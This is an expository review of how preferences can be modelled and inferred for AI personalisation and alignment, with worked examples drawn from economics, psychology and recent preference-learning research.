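Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't justify these assumptions. An analyst might assume, for example, that Mara's regrets the next morning usually identify real mistakes. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must already share some normative assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which answers to Allais's questions are rational. An analyst therefore has to decide whose assumptions to use.

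It may also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls, which makes sense if she wants to win money. Calling also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is even stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calls when her cards make a win likely or when Bob's manner makes a loss likely. With a human brain, we would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

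Alice's answer to a question about what she wants is also behaviour, and it is consistent with a planner that makes her lie about her goals. Asking her would be easier, but using her answer requires assuming that people usually know what they want and say so. This seems reasonable for money and flattery, but less so for the price of an unfamiliar gamble.

A third approach, resource rationality, models people as making good use of limited thinking time. Someone who estimates a price by starting from an arbitrary number and adjusting it may stop early because further thought isn't worth the effort. On this approach, some planners are more plausible than others, and some apparent biases become evidence of how much effort thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it can solve the whole problem, because they think it would be extremely difficult to work out which biases were efficient,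 and in which environments. They also object that the approach wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. This second objection applies to attempts to justify biases by the environments in which humans evolved. A model of one person's shopping could assume that she thinks efficiently without assuming this about evolution, but it would still have to assume that she was pursuing her goals rather than avoiding them.

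Correctly separating Mara's goals from her mistakes would raise another problem, because an assistant could then often get her more of what she wants by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework has no concept of self-determination that would count against this.

### Attitude surveys in economics

Economists often use surveys as a second source of evidence about hidden variables. In a hybrid choice model, which Moshe Ben-Akiva, Daniel McFadden and others developed around 2000, an unobserved attitude influences both what people choose and how they answer survey questions. Suppose a city wants to know why some commuters cycle and others drive. A simple model has three equations:

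- concern for the environment = *a* × education + noise
- agreement with "I worry about pollution" = *b* × concern + noise
- score of cycling relative to driving = *c* × concern − *d* × extra travel time + noise

The analyst estimates all the numbers together, so the survey answers help estimate how concern affects choices. If the relative score for a trip is concern minus 1, the logit rule predicts that a commuter with a concern of 0 will cycle 27% of the time and one with a concern of 2 will cycle 73%.

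Each survey answer measures concern imprecisely, so putting the answers directly into the equation for cycling would be simpler but would distort the estimated effect. The city also has no survey answers from people who will move there in ten years, although it may be able to forecast their education levels.

Many studies that use these models recommend campaigns to change people's attitudes. In 2014, the transport researchers Caspar Chorus and Maarten Kroesen argued that the models usually can't support such advice. First, the choice may cause the attitude. For example, people who take up cycling for exercise may come to see themselves as environmentalists. Second, the data usually compare different people at one time. The jump from 27% to 73% is a difference between two commuters, and a campaign that raised one commuter's concern from 0 to 2 might have a much smaller effect. Surveys that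 follow the same people for years would help with the second problem, and an experiment that randomly assigned the campaign would deal with both.

Akshay Vij and Joan Walker gave a more favourable assessment in 2016. They showed that a model without latent variables can often fit the choices at least as well as a hybrid model, so better predictive fit is a weak reason to add attitudes. But they argue that survey answers can make estimates more precise and correct for measurement error. Chorus and Kroesen's objection also doesn't apply to policies that change something observable. A city that builds a faster cycle path can use the model to predict who will switch, provided the estimated effect of travel time is causal.

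### Impulse and reflection online

Hidden variables can also represent conflict within one person. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model someone who views a stream of videos or posts and has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive side and she continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, her reflective side remains interested with probability *q*. Items are worth *v* to her on average until it loses interest, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something worth *W*.

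A visit therefore has two phases. She watches 1/(1 − *q*) items on average while her reflective side is interested, then another *p*/(1 − *p*) because her impulsive side won't let her leave. This gives:

expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, she doesn't visit. The table shows three examples with *v* = 2 and W = 1.

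| Type of content | *p* | *q* | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that measures only engagement (how much people watch) can't distinguish the last two changes. Both raise the average from five items to nine, but one makes the user much better off and the other much worse off. If the platform keeps making its content more compulsive, engagement rises to ten items at *p* = 5/6, when her utility is zero, and beyond that point she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. The platform in their model is trying to make her happy, so the result isn't explained by a conflict between her happiness and its profits.

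Compulsive content can sometimes benefit the user. Suppose that raising *p* also makes each item more valuable, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, while *q* stays at 0.8. Her utility then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility when *p* is below 0.5 and a bad one when it is above. A platform can't tell which is the case from the length of visits alone, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little more data could help.

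Users may try to correct the platform themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but listens for longer when the app plays something else. If she always keeps using the app, it has no incentive to recommend calm music. To change its recommendations, she has to use it less, so she loses some of the benefit.

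The model represents layers better than a ranking distribution does, because both sides are present during the same visit. But it doesn't determine which side deserves priority. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual preferences, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This assumption is plausible for someone who regrets spending an evening watching videos, but less plausible for the woman who was brought up to be ashamed of wanting to paint.

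### A code for each person

Machine-learning researchers often let a program find the hidden variables, whereas in the models above the analyst decides what they mean. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses two neural networks. The first, an encoder, takes a few of a person's comparisons and estimates a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called her latent code. The second uses the code to score responses for her, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into choice probabilities. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises codes far from a standard distribution. The encoder is a fast approximation to Bayes' rule, so a new person can get a code without retraining.

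The researchers tested variational preference learning on simulated users because they had no large, realistic dataset of people with different preferences. They used existing scores to make some users always prefer the more helpful response and others the more honest one, then removed comparisons on which all the users agreed. A single reward model did no better than chance, while variational preference learning correctly predicted 75% of choices. It still beat the single model when a quarter of the users' answers it used to infer each user's latent variable were wrong.

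Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method can fail without any obvious sign. The scoring network may learn to predict fairly well from the responses alone. The encoder can then avoid the training penalty by giving everyone the same code, which leaves one reward model for all. This happened in every setting they tried with four types of user. To address it, they pair each person with an invented one who makes the opposite choices, and train the encoder to give the two mirror-image codes.

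Tests on real users have been less encouraging. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) compared several methods on conversations from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistent answers. The table includes results for the smallest language model in that study and the smallest in Kim and Kim's.

| Test | One reward model for everyone | Variational preference learning | Kim and Kim's version |
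|---|---|---|---|
| Two invented types, 2024 | 50% | 75% | – |
| Four invented types, 2024 | 53% | 61% | – |
| Two invented types, 2026 | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| Four invented types, 2026 | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Real PRISM users, 2025 | 62% | 58% | – |

The comparison on real users is not quite fair, because the single reward model was trained on more data. But it suggests that, for now, a lot of data about people in general can be more useful than a latent code inferred from one person's few comparisons.

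Other methods give the code a simpler structure. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. A new user answers 10 to 20 questions, which a program selects to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. In a test with real people, participants preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time.

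The weights don't have a fixed meaning, however. Suppose the shared functions measure brevity and warmth, and Ana's weights are 2 and 1. We could replace the functions with brevity plus warmth and brevity minus warmth, give her weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and every response would get the same score. We therefore can't conclude from the data that Ana cares about brevity as such. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sum but requires the weights to be positive or zero and to add up to one, which rules out some but not all of these alternatives.

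All these methods learn from differences between people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) points out that the users in the training data must differ in ways that reveal the shared structure. If they all cared equally about warmth, a program might never learn to separate it from whatever else they valued. Variational preference learning also requires data showing which answers came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for anonymous data, but such a method needs further assumptions because many mixtures of people fit the same data.

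The best results with real people come from surveys. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines variational preference learning with Kim and Kim's correction to infer a code of 32 numbers from a person's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics and trust. Among British and American respondents, a person's own code predicted her other answers 8.7 percentage points more accurately than a stranger's code did. When the program chose the questions, about eight of the 131 gave 94% of the improvement that came from using all her answers.

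Xu and colleagues also used the codes to adjust a language model's answers. The adjustments varied mainly along one dimension, which they interpreted as religious traditionalism. The model predicted new respondents' positions on this dimension fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.73 with their actual positions. In a second survey, the overall gain was smaller, and the adjustments made the model less accurate for people who held the majority view. Xu and colleagues caution that survey answers are different from behaviour. General values predict everyday actions only modestly, so someone's answers about family may be of little use in predicting whether she will visit her mother on a particular day.

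### Is there something to find?

Latent-variable models are the most expressive representation discussed so far. With enough hidden states and a separate decision rule for each kind of question, they can reproduce Mara's cycle, a decoy effect or a preference reversal. They can also represent a person's urge and commitment at the same moment. But this flexibility makes the hidden states harder to identify, because several sets of them may explain the same choices.

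Methods for inferring latent variables vary widely in tractability. Inverse reinforcement learning may have to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers. A trained encoder infers a person's latent variables in a fraction of a second and may need only eight of their answers. However, it relies on patterns learned from thousands of other people, so it may misjudge someone with an unusual combination of values.

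These models can represent preferences more faithfully than a table of utilities, since the decision rule can include the effects of mood, temptation or wording. Most personal codes lack this advantage because they describe a person with the same set of numbers in every situation, whereas Halpern and colleagues argue that preferences are fluid and depend heavily on context. A single code for Mara would mix her preferences on evenings when she is tired with those on evenings when she is resolved. The same method could infer a separate code for each evening, but only if the analyst had several of her choices from that evening.

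Inferring a fixed latent variable also requires assuming that the person already has a settled value to infer. Suppose a model treats each price that a student names for a keyboard as a noisy report of what it is worth to her. If her social security number has led her to name a high price, she will probably name a similar one when asked again. The uncertainty in the model's estimate would then shrink with each answer, even though her social security number helped produce the value being estimated. An analyst could add a hidden state in which the student has no settled price, but would then have to specify how she arrives at one when asked.

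## Latent variables inferred from language

A latent code can help predict what Mara will do, but she can't read it or object to it. Some researchers replace the code with a short description in words. The description is still a latent variable, because they infer it from what a person does or says.

### What words can add

Options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice rarely shows which difference mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she likes small classes, not that she likes names near the start of the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model that scores universities by their features gives no basis for favouring either explanation, but the student could explain her choice in a sentence.

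Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another. "Healthy", "funny" and "helpful" are thick concepts, which describe as well as evaluate. They argue that we are unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse unless we know her reasons.

People can also use language to distinguish their urges, goals and values, and to say when one takes priority. Suppose Mara tells a friend that she usually ends up watching her series, that she wishes she ran more, and that she would drop everything if her mother were ill. She has described an urge, a goal and a value, and said when the value would come first. Her choices might never reveal that condition, since her mother could stay well for years.

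Most systems of this kind use two language models. The first reads a person's past choices, or interviews her, and writes a description of what she cares about. The second predicts her answers to new questions from that description alone, so the accuracy of its predictions shows how much useful information the description contains.

### Models that ask the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. It asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented cases for a third group to judge, such as an article on yoga and mental health. GPT-4 then used the transcript, without summarising it, to estimate how likely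 the person was to say yes to each new case.

GPT-4 made better predictions with the interviews than with no information about the person, although for email addresses only the invented cases produced a statistically significant gain. The main baseline was a paragraph in which people described their own preferences. Interviews beat the paragraph in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure, and people found them no more demanding than writing it. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject, so many of these differences could be due to chance. For articles, open questions also worked significantly better than having people label real articles for the same five minutes.

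Predictions based on people's paragraphs about email addresses were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu, perhaps because they had forgotten about universities. An interviewer that asks about edge cases can uncover exceptions people overlook when they describe their preferences from memory.

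### Profiles written from past judgements

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, start from ratings that people have already given, for example of whether a message is toxic. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a profile of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, uses the profile to predict the rest. The researchers then calculate how much useful information survived:

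share kept = (error with no information − error with the profile) / (error with no information − error with the past ratings themselves)

If the three errors were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would have kept 0.15/0.20 = 75% of the reduction in error. In the four largest of the six datasets, the best profiles kept over 70%. Profiles were more informative than demographic details in every dataset that included demographics, except a survey of American opinions in which political affiliation was highly predictive.

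The 70% is a share of what the second model could learn from the ratings, which may be much less than there is to know about a person. In one of the four datasets, each "rater" was a written value, right or duty, not a person. In two others, sorting people into eight groups, each with one shared profile, worked about as well as giving each person their own. The profiles in those two datasets apparently captured, in large part, each rater's type.

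*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Spotify uses to summarise the listening habits of millions of users in text profiles. In one test, a language model ranked five songs, one of which the user went on to play. The score was 1 if that song came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. The average was 0.66 with no profile, 0.78 with the user's own profile and 0.48 with a stranger's, so the text contained information specific to the user.

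On a separate test of predicting future listening, however, the text profile did worse than a numerical code learned from behaviour, scoring 0.937 against 0.956. The two together scored 0.962, although only about 30% of users got better predictions than from the code alone. The profile improved the ranking of search results by 0.9%, the code by 1.7%, and both together by 2.2%.

Some of the loss may come from how the first model learns to write. There are many valid ways to summarise someone's tastes, and a fluent summary may leave out what matters for prediction. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) proposes rewarding the model for profiles that help rank items correctly.

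### Principles without trade-offs

Constitutional AI trains language models with feedback based on a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, recovering principles from people's choices between chatbot responses. A language model proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as picking the more polite response. A program merges near-duplicates, tests each principle on the data, and keeps those that best match the choices. A language model then uses the resulting list to judge new pairs of responses.

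Language models already share many common preferences, which makes the method hard to test. On ordinary choices, GPT-4o did about as well without any principles as with principles recovered from 65 comparisons. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in the dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% when it used principles recovered from them. The principles contained information about the choices, but GPT-4o still failed to reproduce about a third of them.

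A principle can match people's choices without being their reason. In two large datasets, "choose the overly long response" matched 57% of the choices to which it applied, but few people would say they wanted an overly long response. They may have wanted the extra detail. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of principles could explain the data equally well, and that they cannot show anybody used the principles.

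A list also needs a rule for resolving conflicts. If it favours both accuracy and brevity, it doesn't determine whether a long, accurate answer beats a short one with a small mistake. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same lists. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response, and in the other, each principle had one vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs.

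Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed about which response it favoured roughly 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice. Rewriting vague principles using examples where they had failed raised agreement between the two ways of applying a list to 78%, but hardly changed agreement between models. A representation of preferences must therefore include the model that applies the list and a way of making trade-offs, as well as the list itself.

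### Evaluate, weigh, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decisions that treats trade-offs as a separate stage. A person first evaluates the options by several distinct concepts. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, which they call commensuration, and leaves options unranked where she can't compare them. Finally, she chooses using the resulting ordering, even if it is incomplete.

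Suppose Mara judges three possible evenings by how restful they are, how much they improve her fitness, and what she owes her mother. Ordinarily, she may have no way to weigh fitness against family, so the run and the visit remain unranked and she picks either one. If her mother is ill, she puts family first because her mother has nobody else to help. The model can record this reason along with the ranking.

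A weighted sum of features also combines several evaluations, but it always produces a complete ranking, and its weights don't justify the trade-offs. Concepts such as novelty and helpfulness may also be hard to reduce to observable features. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action advances that goal.

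Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for such concepts, within a more structured model of how people reason. They accept that people often act from habit without going through all the stages of that reasoning. Their model is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and it leaves open how to learn when a particular person will weigh two values against each other. But it shows that a list of principles is incomplete if it names the concepts without describing how people weigh them.

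### What resists description

The concepts may be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a group's shared preference can be captured by written criteria. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts and people's judgements of them, such as votes for stories, prizes for papers and decisions to accept computer code. For each of 42 tasks, language models proposed criteria and scored the texts on them, and the researchers trained a model to predict the judgements from the scores. A second model could learn from the texts directly.

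On a forum for short stories, the written criteria ranked a popular story above a less popular one 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the model trained on the texts. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria captured 16.5 of the model's 29.2 points above chance, or 57%. This share was generally at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers expected, with the criteria capturing about 85% of the predictable votes on a large joke forum.

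The difference affected which texts each model favoured. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the one trained on the texts was right 4.4 times as often as the other. Among computer-generated stories, the model that used criteria favoured dialogue and rising action, while the model trained on the texts favoured rhythm, ambiguity and voice.

Spangher and colleagues took several steps to rule out simpler explanations, such as missing criteria or clues unrelated to quality. But their results concern groups, and the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement. One person's taste might therefore be easier to describe, but the study doesn't test this.

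### Letting people correct the description

People can correct a written description of their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. A language model first listed reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth. Each person then made 20 choices. After each choice, some people saw three statements about what it implied, for example that they loved emotional depth. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could change its strength.

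The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model had not seen. The first row compares the named dimensions with ten random ones, and the other rows show what people's corrections added.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or deleting statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

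Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. But in every case people preferred the summaries that used their corrections, including the one where deleting statements about films did not improve accuracy. So a person's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

Systems may also misapply a correction. Spotify users can add notes to their profiles. In tests, requests such as "more jazz" moved recommendations in the right direction. Requests for less of something were harder to handle, perhaps because a text about avoiding electronic music still resembles texts about electronic music.

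### Reasons invented afterwards

When people explain their choices, they may not be reporting what caused them. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. They then held the chosen photograph and explained their choice, but in three cases the experimenter had used a card trick to hand them the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

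Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option one chose has been swapped for another. Some people justified their choice with features that only the face they had not chosen had, which could not have influenced them. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. A language model that read only the explanations would probably struggle to tell which ones people had invented.

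Later experiments found similar effects with moral and political attitudes, as *Restoring sight in choice blindness* notes, though one might expect people to know these better than their preferences between unfamiliar faces in a choice with no consequences. That study also reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without saying so.

An invented reason doesn't necessarily replace the original preference. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated faces on a ten-point scale and later saw some ratings that differed from their own by three points. They missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked them to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of cases.

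Value profiles and recovered principles carry a similar risk even if the person never explains their choices, because a language model invents the reasons after seeing those choices. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Testing the reasons on new choices exposes those unrelated to the person's behaviour, but not those that merely accompany the real ones. If Mara says she runs for her health but really runs to see a friend, both explanations predict her evening runs equally well until the friend moves away.

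How much this matters depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants to predict Mara's choices needs the real cause. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that reasons can justify an action even if they did not cause it. An assistant that aims to do what Mara could justify might therefore still use the reasons she gives. If she sincerely thinks health is a good reason to run, the assistant could suggest a run even after the friend has gone.

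### Finding a preference or making one

An interview may also change the preferences it is supposed to record. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how people answered the test cases after either an interview or writing a paragraph about their preferences. The share who said yes to each case was similar in both groups. But opposite changes in different people could cancel out, and the comparison can't show whether putting preferences into words changes them, because both groups had already done so.

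Other evidence suggests that asking people to choose could change what they prefer. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, although researchers dispute some of these findings. Mara may start an interview with no view about how fitness compares with family, and form one because the interviewer asks her to choose.

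Kanwal and Tran regard elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form. They propose judging the resulting preferences by whether they stay coherent, whether the person endorses them on reflection, and whether they rest on sound information and are free of manipulation. Sorensen and colleagues describe a procedure that could help with coherence and endorsement. A model infers general values from a person's judgements, and she then revises the values or the judgements until she accepts both. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state in which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together.

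Coherence and endorsement are not enough by themselves. The students whose social security numbers influenced their prices were coherent, and Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants endorsed summaries that predicted no better. Coherence could be a fault if the interviewer produced it by pushing Mara to close a gap she had good reason to leave open.

The other two standards are easier to check from outside. An auditor could look for false claims in the transcript and check whether interviews with different starting points lead similar people to similar conclusions. If they don't, the interviews are helping to create the preferences. That may be acceptable when someone has to make a decision and had no view beforehand, but she should be able to learn how the interviewer chose its questions and then change her answers.

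## Models in which the question changes the preference

If an interviewer's questions help form Mara's preferences, an accurate model of those preferences has to include the questions. The most cautious way is to label each choice with the question that prompted it. More radical models treat a preference as a state that each question can change.

### Choices labelled by frame

A frame is a feature of a decision that can affect what someone chooses without changing the options, such as the wording of a question or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, record each choice as a set of options together with a frame, and then rank the options by one rule:

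x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame

Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. The rule ranks one option above another only if the student would choose it in both frames, that is, after seeing either number. Buying the keyboard for $10 is therefore better than not buying it, and not buying it is better than paying $60. At prices between $16 and $56, the two options are unranked. Each frame works like one function in a set of utilities, where two options are unranked if even one function orders them differently from the rest. The analyst doesn't have to explain why the student's answers differ or assume that she has a true price.

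The ranking never contains a cycle, even if the person's choices between pairs do. Suppose A were ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. If she were offered all three, she could not choose B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available. But she has to choose one, so the three rankings cannot all hold. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes rank an available option above the one the person chose.

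However, the ranking may order very few options. If one wording leads Mara to choose the run over the visit and another leads her to do the opposite, the rule leaves that pair unranked. If this happens with every pair, any of the three evenings could count as best. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the ranking can be extremely coarse when choices conflict severely, although it approaches the standard ranking as the conflicts become smaller.

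The analyst also has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of a person's circumstances, because it affects how much she benefits from food, but treat the time at which she chooses as a frame. Including the question in the description of each option would avoid all conflicts, because "the run, chosen after talking about health" and "the run, chosen after talking about family" would be different options, but her past choices would then offer no guidance to anyone choosing on her behalf.

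### The dispute over purified preferences

Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking more pairs by excluding choices that people make because they misunderstand their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Stepping out this way doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car.

If the analyst asks a person which of her choices should count, her answer is another choice made under its own frame, and adding it to the data can only remove rankings. The answer helps only if the analyst also discards the choices the person rejected, which requires a reason to trust her later answer more than her earlier choices.

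Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

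They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take a cream cake if it is displayed prominently on the counter. The display could also influence SuperReasoner. His abilities would stop him from miscounting the calories, but they might not give him a reason to prefer cake to fruit.

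The objection is strong for mugs and cakes but weaker where the options have an objective order. Infante and colleagues accept that people have probably made a mistake if confusing tariffs lead them to pay more for identical energy. The objection is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who don't assume that people's choices reflect a complete ranking. But their method ranks a pair only if the remaining choices agree, so it may still leave the mug unranked.

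*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by basing it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well she reasons. An analyst could then look for a coherent version of her preferences without claiming that an inner agent already holds it, which answers the charge of psychological implausibility. But coherence doesn't determine what the mug is worth to her, because she could coherently value it at either price. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that rely on the principle that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context from those that rely on the authority of her own choices. If her choices depend on context, an analyst cannot fully respect both principles.

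### Weights that depend on the task

Labelling choices by frame records disagreements between answers but doesn't predict them. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic proposed that people give different weights to the same features depending on what they have to do. In one of their problems, which Slovic describes in his review, people considered two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year:

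| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for the cost of X, for example, would presumably reject it at $55 million. Only 4% of these answers favoured X. Programme X costs about $614,000 for each additional casualty it prevents, so most people seemed willing to pay that amount when choosing but not when filling in the missing number.

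The researchers concluded that people give the more important feature more weight in choice than in matching. When choosing, they can pick the option that is better on that feature, which is easy to do and to justify. When matching, they have to work out a trade-off to fill in a number.

A simple formula shows how changing weights can produce a preference reversal. Suppose Ana scores a bet as follows:

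score = a × ln(probability of winning) + (1 − a) × ln(prize)

The number *a* is the weight on probability. One bet offers a 0.9 chance of $10 and the other a 0.2 chance of $45, so both have an expected value of $9.

| Task | Weight on probability | 0.9 chance of $10 | 0.2 chance of $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Pricing | 0.3 | 1.58 | 2.18 |

Ana chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one. Because the bets have equal expected values, her ranking switches exactly at *a* = 1/2.

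We can calculate her prices by finding the certain payment with the same score as each bet. With the pricing weight, the safer bet is worth $9.56 and the riskier one $22.58. With the choice weight, they are worth $8.54 and $4.03. Most of the discrepancy therefore comes from overpricing the riskier bet, which is also the main source of reversals in experiments. These numbers are only illustrative, but there is some direct evidence that attention shifts between tasks. In a 1989 study by David Schkade and Eric Johnson, people who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time looking at the prizes when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference between the two tasks.

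This model is more useful than a list of labelled choices because weights estimated from a few bets can predict answers about other bets. However, each new task may need a new weight, and the model provides no basis for saying which weight is correct.

### Considerations that arrive in order

Process models explain how different questions can lead to different weights. In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory, in which people judge what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions. A student who owns a mug first thinks of reasons to keep it, while a student choosing between a mug and money first thinks of reasons to take the money. The reasons each student thinks of first make the opposing reasons harder to recall, so the order affects the price they put on the mug.

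In a test of this idea, changing the order in which people listed their reasons eliminated the usual gap between owners and choosers. It could also produce a similar gap among people who owned nothing. These results are hard to explain if owners ask for more only because they dislike losses. They also suggest that an interviewer could influence someone's preferences without giving her any new information.

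In decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, a person's attention moves between features of the options, and each moment of attention adds to or subtracts from a running total. She makes a choice once the total reaches a threshold.

In a simplified version, Mara is choosing between her series and a visit to her mother. A running total rises by one each time she thinks about how tired she is, which she does 60% of the time, and falls by one each time she thinks about her mother. She chooses the series when the total reaches 3, or the visit when it reaches −3.

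| How she decides | Chance of choosing the series |
|---|---|
| On her first thought | 60% |
| At a total of 3 or −3 | 77% |
| At 3 or −3, after a question that makes her think of her mother first | 61% |
| At 3 or −3, after a question that makes her think of her tiredness first | 88% |

The same process predicts that she will take an average of about eight thoughts to decide if nobody prompts her. An analyst can therefore use response times as well as choices to estimate her threshold and what she attends to. In the full theory, thoughts can also differ in strength, and their influence can fade.

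A 2001 version by Robert Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend covers larger menus and can reproduce the effect of a decoy. Similar options inhibit each other in this model, so when the total for a clearly inferior laptop falls below zero, it raises the total for the better laptop. But Marius Usher and James McClelland reproduced this effect in 2004 with a model in which disadvantages weigh more than advantages. Choices alone may therefore show that a preference depends on the menu without showing which process causes this.

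### Questions as measurements

Query theory and decision field theory assume that a person has a definite state of mind at each moment, but quantum models don't. According to Kanwal and Tran, quantum models represent a preference as a mixture of possible answers that collapses when someone asks about it. These models use the mathematics of quantum theory but don't require the brain to be a quantum computer.

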